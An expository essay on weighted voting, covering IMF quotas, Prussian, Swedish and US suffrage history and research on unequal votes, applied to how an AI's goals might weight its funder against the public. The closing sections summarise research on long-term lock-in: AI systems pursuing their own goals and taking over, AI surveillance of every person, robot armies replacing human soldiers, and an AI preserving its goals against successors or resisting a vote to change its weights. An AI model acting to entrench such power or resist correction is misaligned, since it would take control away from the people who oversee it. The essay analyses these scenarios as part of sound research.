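Each member of the IMF has a quota, which sets how much the country contributes, how much it can normally borrow, its share of any new reserve assets the IMF creates, and most of its votes (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, *A Challenging Imperative*, 2025). The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on several major currencies. A country has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member.

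Ethiopia, for example, has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). About 3,007 of those votes come from the quota and the other 1,452 are basic votes, so Ethiopia has 0.09% of the votes but only 0.06% of the quotas. Basic votes are the equal part of a mixed rule like the one Tangian derives from Aristotle.

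The share of IMF votes divided equally among members has shrunk. The 1944 agreement gave each country 250 basic votes, which would have made up about 11% of all votes if every country at the conference had joined. Quotas then grew many times over while the 250 stayed the same, so by the early 2000s basic votes were only about 2% of the total. Contributors gained weight without any decision to abolish the equal votes. A reform agreed in 2008 has since fixed basic votes at about 5.5% of the total, half the original share.

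Raymond Mikesell, an economist at the US Treasury, worked out the first quota formula in 1943 and described the process in a memoir half a century later. Mikesell's superior, Harry Dexter White, wanted a formula based on income, trade and reserves, but had already chosen the main results. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion, Britain and its colonies about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. These were the main wartime allies, in an order that the American government had settled for political reasons. Mikesell tried dozens of combinations before finding one that came close:

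quota = (2% of national income + 5% of gold and dollar reserves + 10% of average imports + 10% of the largest swing in exports) × (1 + average exports / national income)

A country with an income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, imports of $500 million, an export swing of $200 million and exports of $600 million would get ($200 million + $50 million + $50 million + $20 million) × 1.06, or about $339 million. Anyone could check this arithmetic, but the percentages came from working backwards from the desired ranking. An AI developer could likewise choose the stakeholders' weights first and then find a neutral-looking formula that produces them.

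Governments bargained over the results at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, which gave the United States 31% of the planned quotas and China 6%. The present formula dates from 2008:

calculated share ∝ (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each item is the country's share of the world total. GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of what an economy produces. The formula uses a blend of GDP at market exchange rates (60%) and GDP adjusted for differences in prices (40%). Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much trade and capital flows fluctuate. The power of 0.95 slightly favours small countries, so an economy 100 times as large as another on every item gets a share only 79 times as large.

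Colodenco and colleagues argue that the IMF's formula favours rich countries, partly because its measure of openness counts some cross-border flows twice. They would give GDP more weight and adjust more of it for price differences between countries. China would do better under that version, so a country's share still depends a good deal on which variables are chosen.

### Why the shares change slowly

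The formula only guides negotiations. Actual quotas have followed economic growth at a distance, as these rounded figures show, with GDP at market exchange rates:

| Year | US share of quotas | US share of world GDP | China's share of quotas | China's share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 21% | 25% | 3% | 2–3% |
| 2000 | 18% | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| 2010 | 17% | 23% | 4% | 9% |
| 2024 | 17% | 26% | 6% | 17% |

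China now has about the same share as the Bretton Woods conference gave it in 1944, though its economy has become the second largest in the world. (The government in Taiwan held China's seat until 1980.)

By this measure, the United States has had less than its economic share throughout. But adjusted for prices, its share of the world economy was about 15% in 2024, which makes its quota look slightly too large. Other rich countries are more clearly overrepresented. According to Colodenco and colleagues, Japan has 6.14% of the votes with 3.5% of world GDP, while China has 6.08% with more than 18%. Relative to GDP, Japan therefore has about five times as many votes as China.

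American influence comes mainly from the amendment rule. Changing quotas takes 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block a change on its own. Members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% for general reviews of quotas in 1969, when the United States still had more than 20% of the votes. It has kept its veto even though its share has fallen since 1944. Under the old threshold, it would have lost the veto in the 1980s.

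Colodenco and colleagues calculate that strictly applying the present formula to all quotas would cut the United States to 13.99% of the votes and raise China to 13.84%. They quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista's remark that "veto power is used to protect veto power", and they consider the change politically impossible because the United States would have to vote to give up its own veto.

The United States' wish to protect its veto doesn't fully explain the lack of change, though. The IMF usually applies the formula only to newly created quotas. Suppose members increased quotas by half and divided all the new ones by the formula. China's share of the votes would rise from 6.08% to about (6.08 + 0.5 × 13.84) / 1.5 = 8.7%, while the United States would fall only to about 15.7%. If the formula's results stayed the same, the United States would drop below 15% only after a third such increase,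 so it could accept a substantial correction now and keep its veto for years. It is probably also reluctant because of its rivalry with China, and perhaps because it fears, like the elite in Acemoglu and colleagues' example, that one correction would lead to others.

### The reviews since 2010

The IMF has to review its quotas at least every five years. The last review to shift them substantially was the 14th, which members agreed to in December 2010. It doubled total quotas and moved about 6 percentage points of quota to underrepresented countries. China's share rose from 4.0% to 6.4%, and the American share fell only from 17.7% to 17.4%.

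Even this took more than five years to come into force. The increases depended on a change to the IMF's Articles of Agreement that needed American approval, which the US Congress withheld until December 2015. According to the IMF, members could pay for their new quotas only after the change took effect on 26 January 2016. By then the next review had missed its deadline of December 2015, according to the IMF's *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors on Progress*. That review ended in 2020 without an increase.

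In December 2023, members agreed in the 16th review to raise every quota by 50%, from a total of about 476 billion SDRs to about 715 billion, which left each member's share of the total unchanged. Colodenco and colleagues say that an increase without any redistribution was unprecedented in recent history. Context.ph reports that many members would also have supported a realignment, but members left that to the 17th review. They asked the IMF's executive board to develop possible approaches, including a new formula, by June 2025.

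According to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, members postponed that work to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles for future discussion. They endorsed the principles in April 2026. In the text, published in Aljadaan's *Chair’s Statement Fifty-Third Meeting of the IMFC*, members commit to work on a new formula and agree that quotas should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy while protecting the poorest. But they also call for gradual reform and for "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

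A limit on change makes agreement easier, since no country has to accept a large loss at once, but it can also make corrections very slow. If each review raised China's share by 2.4 points, as the 14th did, China would need four reviews, or about 20 years at the normal pace, to reach the share the formula already gives it. Countries that grew quickly during those 20 years would then need corrections too.

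The 50% increase had not taken effect by autumn 2026. Lawder, a Reuters journalist, reported in April that Congress had left it out of that year's spending bill and that the administration had asked for it again for the following year. In May, the IMF extended the deadline for members to consent to 15 November and kept consent open for the increases agreed in 2010. In mid-October, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking congressional approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He also said that any future realignment should follow members' relative positions in the world economy and a new formula.

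Underrepresented members can agree that the present shares are wrong but want different things from that formula. The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026) reports that the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil, want the IMF to develop options for a "meaningful quota realignment" as soon as possible. By October the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. A formula based mainly on GDP would help large, fast-growing economies but could hurt poor countries that are growing slowly.

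### Rules that lasted and holders that changed

In Prussia, the rule lasted while many of the people it favored changed. Officials recalculated the classes from recent tax payments, so a family that became relatively poorer lost votes automatically. At the IMF, the principle of votes for contributions has also lasted, though members have replaced the formula. The countries with the most votes have kept their positions for longer, because a country whose economy grows doesn't gain votes until other members agree.

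Automatic recalculation would probably have given China far more votes by now, but it would do nothing for members or voters without money. If an AI project gives funders one vote per billion dollars and the public one vote, a company that pays 4 billion outweighs the public 4 to 1. If a second company then pays 12 billion, the first has only a quarter of the companies' votes, but together they outweigh the public 16 to 1. Judging whether the funders' excess weight has faded therefore requires comparing them with the public as well as with each other.

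Larger contributors gained weight in both systems. In Prussia, rising income inequality made votes more unequal under a fixed rule, and at the IMF, rising quotas reduced the importance of a fixed number of basic votes. The gap between rich countries' share of IMF votes and their share of the world economy has also grown. They still have about 60% of the votes, but their share of the world economy, adjusted for prices, fell from 65% in the 1980s to just over 40% in 2023.

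### Whether contributors need votes to contribute

The main defence of votes for money is that people and countries won't provide large sums if the recipients can outvote them. The principles of April 2026 state that voice in the IMF brings responsibilities, including "effective support" for the institution, which is close to this argument. A lender has a legitimate interest in how the IMF makes loans if it fears its money will go to countries that can't repay it.

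The defence is weak for Prussia, where people had to pay their taxes whether or not they liked their share of the votes. It is stronger for the IMF, because no country's quota can rise without that country's consent. But this right already protects contributors from having to pay more, so the defence doesn't show that the United States also needs a veto over changes to other countries' quotas. The veto doesn't protect it from bad loans either, because the executive board normally approves loans by a simple majority, which the rich countries together hold.

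Votes also don't guarantee contributions, since the United States has the most votes and is among the countries that have delayed the increase since 2023. A defender could reply that Congress would be even less willing to pay if the United States had fewer votes, which is hard to test. The BRICS countries want to keep voluntary contributions from affecting quotas or votes, so that a rich member can't buy influence by offering extra money. Colodenco and colleagues suggest a more ambitious change: separating the roles of quotas, so that a country's votes on governance and its access to loans need not depend on the same number.

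For an AI project, the defence applies best to money that the funder has yet to pay. A company that has already paid for the computers can't take that money back if the public is given more weight, though it may refuse to pay for the next system, and other investors may take note. A right to refuse further payments, with some control over how the project spends its money, might be enough to keep the company contributing without a veto over the weights that the AI gives to everyone else.

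## What changed after unequal votes were made equal

The United States and Sweden both equalised votes and left good records of what followed, so they are more informative here than Prussia, which kept its unequal votes for almost 70 years, or the IMF, which still has its own. In the 1960s, American courts forced the states to draw legislative districts with equal populations, and the states soon shifted money towards the areas that had gained votes. Sweden gave almost every adult one local vote from 1919, but places where citizens' meetings made the decisions spent much less on the poor than places with elected councils, probably because landowners and employers could still dominate the meetings.

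### American districts and state money

Before 1962, the districts that elected American state legislators varied widely in population. In Connecticut, the city of Hartford had two representatives for 180,000 residents and the town of Hebron had two for 1,800, so a Hebron resident had 100 times the weight of a Hartford resident. Rural areas generally gained at the expense of cities and suburbs. The legislators who could have redrawn the districts owed their seats to the existing lines. Florida's legislators deadlocked over redistricting several times in the 1940s and 1950s, which left the lines of the 1920s in place.

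The Supreme Court ended this in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) and later cases, which required districts of equal population. Every state had complied by about 1972. Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder (2002), in *Equal Votes, Equal Money*, used the change to test whether extra votes had brought extra money. For about 3,000 counties, they compared seats per person in 1960 with what equal districts would have given. They then looked at how much the state paid per person to each county's local governments for purposes such as roads, schools and welfare.

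The table shows how much more money a county received if it had twice as many seats per person in 1960 as another county in the same state:

| | Average of 1957 and 1962 | Average of 1977 and 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 26% | 8% |
| Allowing for poverty, income and turnout | 13% | 4% |

(These percentages apply the estimated formula exactly. The researchers' own round figure for the 13% is 20%.)

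Most of the advantage therefore disappeared. Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same pattern when they analyzed each year separately, so the advantage had largely disappeared by 1977, five years after the last round of redistricting. They don't track it between 1962 and 1977, so it may have disappeared sooner. The remaining advantage was mostly in the South, where rural Democrats continued to dominate many legislatures through the 1970s.

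In 47 of 48 states, a county's share of state money tended to rise when it gained representation and fall when it lost representation. If some lasting feature of rural counties, such as public sympathy for farmers, had brought them both seats and money, their funding should not have fallen when they lost seats.

The researchers estimate that equal districts redirected about $7 billion a year to counties that previously had too few seats. The most under-represented 5% of counties gained nearly $90 per person per year, and the most over-represented 5% lost about $268. The $7 billion total is rough. The calculation assumes that the states' total payments stayed the same, so gains should equal losses, but in a draft from 2000 the gains add up to $7.1 billion and the losses to only $4.4 billion.

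Earlier studies mostly concluded that redistricting made little difference, because they measured how much states spent, not who received the money. Conservative suburbs gained seats along with cities that wanted more spending, so total spending hardly changed. Comparing an AI's average benefit to all parties before and after a correction could lead to the same mistake. If the correction moved 10 points of benefit from the company to the public, the average would stay the same.

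Making districts equal did not compensate the underrepresented counties for the money they had missed. That would have required states to favour those counties for a while, just as the public would need more than half the weight to make up for ten years of being outweighed 4 to 1. The counties that once had too many seats still had a slight advantage around 1980, and they presumably kept the roads and schools built with the extra money.

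Seats were also only one source of influence, since having twice as many brought far less than twice the money. *The Last Shall Be Last* uses data on individual districts in six states and confirms the rural advantage, but also finds that districts with more immigrants or non-white residents received less money. Making district populations equal would not by itself remove that bias.

### Sweden's votes in proportion to tax

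Sweden gave local votes to all local taxpayers, including companies, in 1862. A year later, parliament made the votes proportional to taxes, with no upper limit. The decision was unanimous, perhaps because companies were so few and small that nobody foresaw how powerful they would become. By 1871, 54 of about 2,400 rural municipalities each had one taxpayer with a majority of the votes. In 1900, one industrial company had 87,974 votes, while the average taxpayer had about 50.

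As in Prussia, voting weight moved to industry without any change in the rule. Interests outside farming had a majority in 206 municipalities in 1872 and in 781 by 1909. Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors used this shift to study school spending, which the municipalities controlled, in *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education* (2021). Landowners generally opposed school spending because they relied on children's labour, while industrialists wanted educated workers.

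Lindgren and colleagues followed 2,193 municipalities from 1881 to 1909. While landowners had a majority, its size made no clear difference to school spending. Once other interests passed 50% of the votes, spending rose with their share. The researchers estimate that spending was 90% to 120% higher where those interests had all the votes than where landowners had a majority, with most of the increase coming within about four years. Spending had not been rising unusually in the years before votes shifted. The result also held after the researchers allowed for changes in income, which matters because a new factory brings both votes and tax revenue.

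The estimate of a 90% to 120% increase is probably too high. The formula measures how far the vote share exceeds 50%, which can be at most 50 percentage points, but the calculation uses a maximum of 100. Correcting this gives an increase of about 40% to 50%, which is still large.

*Elites and the expansion of education in nineteenth‐century Sweden*, by Andersson and Berger (2018), reports that school spending was higher where political power was more unequal. Lindgren and colleagues object that it compares municipalities only in 1871. The two studies also address different questions, since votes can be very unequal whether landowners or industrialists hold most of them.

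If the majority result is right, even a large correction can have little or no effect when it leaves the same group with a majority. Cutting the landowners' share from 90% to 60% would have had little effect on schools, while cutting it from 60% to 30% would have had a considerable one. Likewise, an AI project that decides by majority could cut a funder's share of the votes from 80% to 55% without changing any decision. In the American legislatures, by contrast, members bargained over how to divide money, so even a small change in seats could change payments slightly.

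### Swedish towns after equal suffrage

In 1900 Parliament limited each voter to 5,000 local votes, and in 1909 it lowered the limit to 40. A law passed in December 1918 gave almost everyone over 23 one vote and required municipalities with more than 1,500 people to elect a council. Smaller municipalities could choose, and most kept the traditional meeting, which any voter could attend.

Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom (2014), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation*, found that places with meetings spent 40% to 60% less per person on welfare than places with councils. They compared only municipalities just below 1,500 people with those just above, because across all municipalities, those with meetings were smaller and might have chosen meetings for reasons connected with welfare. The two groups were very similar on 22 characteristics measured before the reform, and local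 officials couldn't falsify their populations to avoid the rule tied to that threshold, because the church kept the registers.

Only about 16% of the municipalities just below the line used meetings, since many others had chosen a council or had to keep one for five years after adopting it. Welfare spending just below the line was on average about 10% lower than just above it. If the meetings caused the whole difference, municipalities that used them must have spent about 46% less than they would have with a council (based on dividing the two effects, in logarithms). A second comparison, based on populations in 1918, gave similar results, although the two shared at most 23% of their observations.

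Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom argue that the old elites, such as large landowners and employers, found meetings easier to control than elected councils. The chairman, who was often one of them, served for four years and put each proposal to the meeting for a yes or no. People voted openly unless someone asked for a secret ballot, so a farm worker might have to oppose an employer in public. The meetings had no parties to organise poorer voters. Average attendance was 14% in a sample of meetings with recorded votes, while turnout in most council elections was above 50%.

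Spending patterns support this explanation. The extra money that councils spent went to aid for people outside institutions, much of it for unemployed workers, who could vote and often belonged to unions. Councils spent no more on poorhouses, whose residents couldn't vote until 1945.

Councils didn't always free voters from the elite either. In 19% of council elections between 1919 and 1938, only one party or list stood. In a few places, only one man voted in the first election after the reform because the local elite had already settled the result. Among municipalities required to have councils, those with competing parties spent 18% more on welfare than those without. This comparison is less reliable than the one at 1,500 people, since places where one group could keep rivals out may have differed in other ways.

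Meetings might also spend less for reasons unrelated to an elite. A Spanish study quoted in Club Troppo's *Direct democracy and small government* (2017) found that towns run by meetings spent about 8% less than towns with representatives, and attributed this to voters' ability to restrain spending on special interests. The much larger gap in Sweden, and the low spending under one-party councils, fit elite influence better. But Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom had no systematic records of who held power before and after 1919, and relied on historians' studies of particular places.

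They also compare two ways of using equal votes, rather than equal votes with unequal ones. Welfare spending may also have risen in places with meetings, but by less. The study is therefore good evidence that equal votes can produce very different policies under different procedures, but it can't show how much of the elite's earlier influence survived.

### When informal power cancels a correction

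Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explain how an elite could lose its formal advantage and still get the policies it wants. In their model, a small elite and many citizens compete in every period to decide policy. The elite can spend money on informal power, such as lobbying, bribery, control of parties or armed force. The citizens' power varies unpredictably, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it because they have the votes. Whichever side has more power in total chooses the current policy and the next period's political system.

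The citizens could buy informal power too, but each has little to gain. If a dispute is worth $100 million to one company and $200 million in total to 10 million members of the public, each person stands to gain only $20 and will probably leave the lobbying to others.

Suppose the company spends $10 million a year on lobbying, which gives it a 70% chance of winning each dispute over the AI's weights. It stops there because the benefit of spending another dollar would be worth less than a dollar. A correction then gives the public enough extra votes to offset $5 million of that lobbying. This lowers the company's chance of winning, so spending more becomes worthwhile again until it reaches $15 million, where its chance is back to 70%. The company is $5 million a year worse off, but the public wins no more often than before.

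Acemoglu and Robinson call this invariance. It requires that a dollar buys as much informal power after the reform as before. It also depends on the simplifying assumptions that each additional dollar of influence takes the elite the same effort as the last, that the new votes add a fixed amount to the citizens' power, and that winning is valuable enough to keep the elite spending. The elite makes up only part of its loss if the reform makes informal power less effective, or if influence becomes more expensive as the elite buys more of it.

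A bigger correction doesn't always help in this model. Up to a point, giving citizens more votes can make the elite win more often, because the elite has more to gain from escaping the system and spends more to do so. Beyond that point, the elite may find the contest hopeless and stop spending, which makes democracy permanent. If the political system is also harder to change than policy, the model can produce a "captured democracy", which keeps elections but adopts the elite's policies even more often than a non-democracy would.

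Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept large plantations and low wages in place through violence, intimidation and restrictions on workers' movement, and later took away most Black people's votes. The redistricting of the 1960s is evidence against a general rule that economic outcomes stay the same when voting power changes, since almost everywhere the areas that gained voting power also gained money.

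### Why the cases differ, and what that means for AI

Outside enforcement helped make votes equal in both countries, so it can't by itself explain why the two differ. American courts overruled state legislatures, and Sweden's parliament overruled local taxpayers. But the American rule was unusually easy to check, because anyone could count the people in a district and the courts tolerated differences of no more than a few per cent.

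An earlier Swedish law was enforced more weakly. The act of 1862 guaranteed votes to tenant farmers, partly to stop large landowners from holding a majority. *Under the landlord's thumb* (Uppenberg and Olsson, 2022) describes how many landlords wrote contracts that reserved the tenants' votes for themselves. The King in Council, which heard appeals, repeatedly declared this unlawful, but the practice remained widespread. Landlords were so dominant that they rarely had to use the clauses.

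In an AI project, a regulator or court would be like the American courts if it could order equal weights without the funder's consent and test whether the trained model follows them. A company's published promise of 1 to 1 weights would be closer to the Swedish act if the company could still require raters by contract to follow its own policy.

The groups that lost votes also differed in how much they had at stake and what they kept. America's over-represented counties had about 68 million residents in 1980, who lost an average of about $64 each a year, so few had enough at stake to pay for lobbying. Sweden's landowners and employers were a small group with a lot to lose, and they kept their land and their control over other people's jobs. A company that funds an AI is more like the Swedish elite, because after the weights are equalised it may still own the computers, employ the people who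 train the model, and have more money for lobbying than any member of the public. Sweden is therefore probably the better guide to what would happen if developers equalised the weights and changed nothing else.

Finally, whoever runs a vote can influence its result, even when all votes are equal. Suppose 60 of the 100 members of a public assembly want to ban the AI from recommending the company's products, and would accept a warning label as second best. The other 40 want no restriction. If a company employee chairs the assembly and asks only whether to require a label, the label passes by 60 to 40 and the ban never comes to a vote. The company has avoided the ban that most members wanted, although every member had an equal vote. The staff who choose which answers raters compare have similar power.

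As with open voting, raters may hesitate to prefer answers that harm the company's interests if it can see each rater's judgments and decide whom to hire again. If taking part costs people a day's pay, those who can't afford to lose it will have no effective weight, however many votes the rules give them.

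## Why advanced AI might keep its first weights for very long

In the historical cases, unequal weights usually shrank or ended because of events their beneficiaries couldn't control. Revolution ended Prussia's three-class system, and courts forced American states to redraw their districts. Advanced AI could let whoever holds power when it arrives control most such events. A weighting of 4 to 1 in a funder's favour might then last for thousands or even millions of years, though this argument depends on assumptions about technology and politics that some economists and lawyers reject.

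### What has ended unequal weights before

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list reasons why past governments didn't last. The table combines their list with the cases of unequal votes:

| Cause of change | Example | How advanced AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | New leaders changed policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
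| War | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A single world power would have no rivals |
| Revolt | The Prussian revolution of 1918 | Loyal machines could replace soldiers and workers |
| New wealth | Industrialists outvoted landowners in Prussia and Sweden | The first owners of AI might also own most new wealth |
| Outside courts | American courts required equal districts | A power that controls all enforcement could ignore a court |

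Removing some of these causes might make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Preventing revolt is probably more important. A ruler with a loyal robot army would no longer depend on human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

### How an institution could preserve a goal

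Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone would do so.

The first step is to store the goal exactly, which computers can do by keeping several copies and using the digit that most copies agree on. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart. It would also replace any copies destroyed by an earthquake or fire.

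The numbers 4 and 1 are easier to store than their meaning. Suppose that after 300 years the company has merged with a rival and half the public lives on other planets. The formula doesn't determine whose interests should now get the weight of 4. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a whole AI that has discussed many difficult cases with the founders. The institution could restart this AI whenever it needed a ruling.

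The institution also needs AI systems that pursue the goal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Current models are a poor basis for such a guarantee because a few hundred training examples can change their values. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the systems need only human-level ability and an institution that could ban rival AIs could run slow and expensive checks on its own. If developers never solve even this version, AI systems with goals of their own may take over, and the company's and the public's weights might both vanish.

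An AI that starts with the right goal still has to learn about the world, and learning might change what it wants. The institution could have the original AI examine its successors' decisions. Before an important decision, the institution could restart many copies of the original, show each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. This assumes that the original can distinguish corruption from a sensible response to new facts. If a successor concludes that 4 to 1 has become unfair because ten times as many people now depend on the AI, the original could regard that conclusion as either. An institution that feared any change could avoid such questions by stopping research in philosophy, or even all technological progress.

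Finally, the institution has to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues call it a "dominant institution" and assume it starts with uncontested military and economic power. It could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost around $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, to rent computing power that roughly matched or exceeded that of a human brain. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, which would bring the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000 by 2032. The institution might need much less surveillance than this if it could still stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

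Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about those on alignment and drift. They are most confident that a society willing to give up growth and new technology could stay the same for millions of years. They also argue that lock-in becomes more likely over time. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it has a 63% chance of entering one within 1,000 years. This argument works only if some states are permanent.

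### How short-term control could become long-term control

A funder might not need all this technology at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. After seven such periods, they would have ruled for 1,270 years. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A company with a temporary veto over changes to its weight could use that time to make the veto harder to remove.

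Several of MacAskill's other mechanisms could affect stakeholder weights. People will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their children. If a company designs most of the new members of the public to agree with it, raising the public's weight from 1 to 10 will do little to restrain the company. Goldstein and Salib (2026) similarly point out in *Liberalism Forever* that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters.

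Weights could also last without a single world power. Two countries could build their military and police AIs to enforce a treaty that fixed each side's share. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could take territory from its first owners. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems. If so, how people first divide them up could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

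MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The estimate is a personal judgment about the future as a whole, so it doesn't give the probability that a funder's excess weight will last.

### Preserving a rule for changing the weights

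The same technology could protect a weighting that is meant to change. Suppose two AIs both start by weighting the company and the public 4 to 1. The first AI's goal is to use that ratio. The second's goal is to use the weights most recently chosen by a public assembly that votes every ten years. Both store their goals exactly and check their successors against the original. If the assembly votes for 1 to 1, the first AI has reason to resist and the second has reason to obey. The second would also resist a company that tried to cancel the vote.

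Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything "except for a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such protection might work better than an ordinary law. Swedish landlords could write contracts that took away their tenants' votes, but an AI whose goal was to count those votes would have reason to disregard the contracts.

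Exact preservation would protect a bad rule just as well as a good one. If the rule lets the assembly change the weights only with the company's consent, the company has a permanent veto. A good rule can also fail if the AI or the company influences what the voters want.

Protecting the rule against everybody may take a lot of power. MacAskill had proposed locking in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a central power strong enough to do this might create the dominance it was supposed to prevent. This objection seems serious for a world government but weaker for a rule inside a single AI that people can still shut down.

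### How ownership could increase the first share

A funder's influence could grow even if its weight in the AI's goals never changed. In *Machine intelligence and capital* (2014), Christiano gives three reasons why someone who owns 1% of the world's resources can't normally expect to keep that share for centuries. Most income goes to workers, so owning 1% of all capital brings in only about 0.3% of world income. Governments also tax large fortunes, and owners die and leave their money to people with other values. If machines did nearly all the work, the owner would also own about 1% of the machines and receive their earnings. The owner could then leave the fortune to an AI manager with the same values.

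The share could also increase. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a shortage of workers used to limit inequality from capital. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the extra hammers, this limit disappears, and whoever saves the most or earns the highest returns owns a growing share of wealth.

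Suppose the company owns four times as much as the public and both earn the same return, but the company reinvests 90% of its income and the public 50%. At a return of 5% a year, the ratio doubles to 8 to 1 in about 36 years. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher under full automation. At 30%, the ratio doubles in about seven years.

If people expect early wealth to matter this much, they may start competing for it before the technology exists. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which households' wealth determines their share of the gains from AI. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%.

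Early owners could still miss out on later growth. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that the fastest-growing businesses often need little outside capital. Many industrialists began with a small loan and one factory, so new fortunes could displace old ones in Prussia. Trammell and Patel reply that this source of turnover will disappear when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that investors own. But if AI systems came to own capital themselves, as Christiano fears, the funder's share could shrink without the public gaining anything.

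Wealthy stakeholders also have to turn their wealth into influence over the AI, whether by buying votes, lobbying or owning the computers. Voters can interfere with this. Goldstein and Salib argue that a company that owned all the AI labour in a democracy would be an easy target for heavy taxes or regulation, and they note that the United States broke up Standard Oil. Trammell and Patel agree that democracies could redistribute more easily once they no longer had to reward hard work. But they expect capital to move to countries with low taxes, so taxing it effectively would require international agreement.

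### Doubts about a dominant AI and about "forever"

Hanson doubts that immortality produces stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". A program from 1990 can be preserved without a single error and still fail to run on a new computer. Finnveden and colleagues' checks are designed to catch changes in the AI's goals. They offer less protection against changes in the world that make those goals hard to apply, unless the institution is powerful enough to prevent those changes too.

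That makes the assumption of dominance especially important. Hanson thinks dominance could arise only if a single AI very quickly outgrew everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Goldstein and Salib see lock-in as mainly a political question. They observe that no institution in history has met Finnveden and colleagues' definition of dominance, and ask why the many groups in a democracy would hand permanent power to one institution when elections and the separation of powers exist to prevent that. MacAskill answers that nobody may have to agree to it, because if AI accelerates its own development, a small lead could soon become decisive.

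A funder's excess weight in one AI could last without world dominance if nobody who wanted to change the weights could retrain the AI, replace it or do without it. A national system backed by a friendly government might meet that condition for decades, though a new government could end it.

Competition between several AIs makes the first weights less likely to last, but any new weights won't necessarily be fairer. Users might move to an AI that gives them more weight, but an AI that spends nothing on the public could reinvest more and outgrow one that weights everyone equally. Hanson describes such a process, in which competition eventually makes the "fittest" values the most common. The first weights would then hardly matter, and the public could end up with less than it had at 4 to 1.

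Hanson also objects to the word "forever", because he expects a civilisation from Earth to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in, but a billion years would be practically permanent for the people living under the weights. Hanson (2025) raises a more practical objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, where he questions whether all influence over AI must come early. There might instead be a long period in which people react to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. The first weights would then be only one influence among many.

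### Whether reflection or trade could make the first weights matter less

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection will bring most people to the same values, even with the help of very intelligent AI. People start from different views and would choose different ways of reflecting, and many wouldn't want to act on conclusions that went against their interests. A funder might therefore think for a long time and still not decide that the public should count equally. Great wealth may not make people much more generous either. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

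Trade doesn't require anyone to change their values. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord imagines Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. Paul stops eating meat, and in return Victoria gives money to fight poverty. Each thinks the world is better for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that similar deals could give a small group nearly everything it wants, if one group cared mainly about our galaxy and the other mainly about all other galaxies.

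How much the weights matter therefore depends on what the parties want. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of computing power so as to maximise the weighted total of benefits, with weights of 4 to 1:

- If each unit is worth the same to both parties but the company has no use for more than 10, the company gets 10 and the public gets 90.
- If an extra unit is worth less to each party the more it already has, in inverse proportion, the company gets 80 and the public 20.
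- If every unit is worth the same to both parties, without limit, the company gets all 100.

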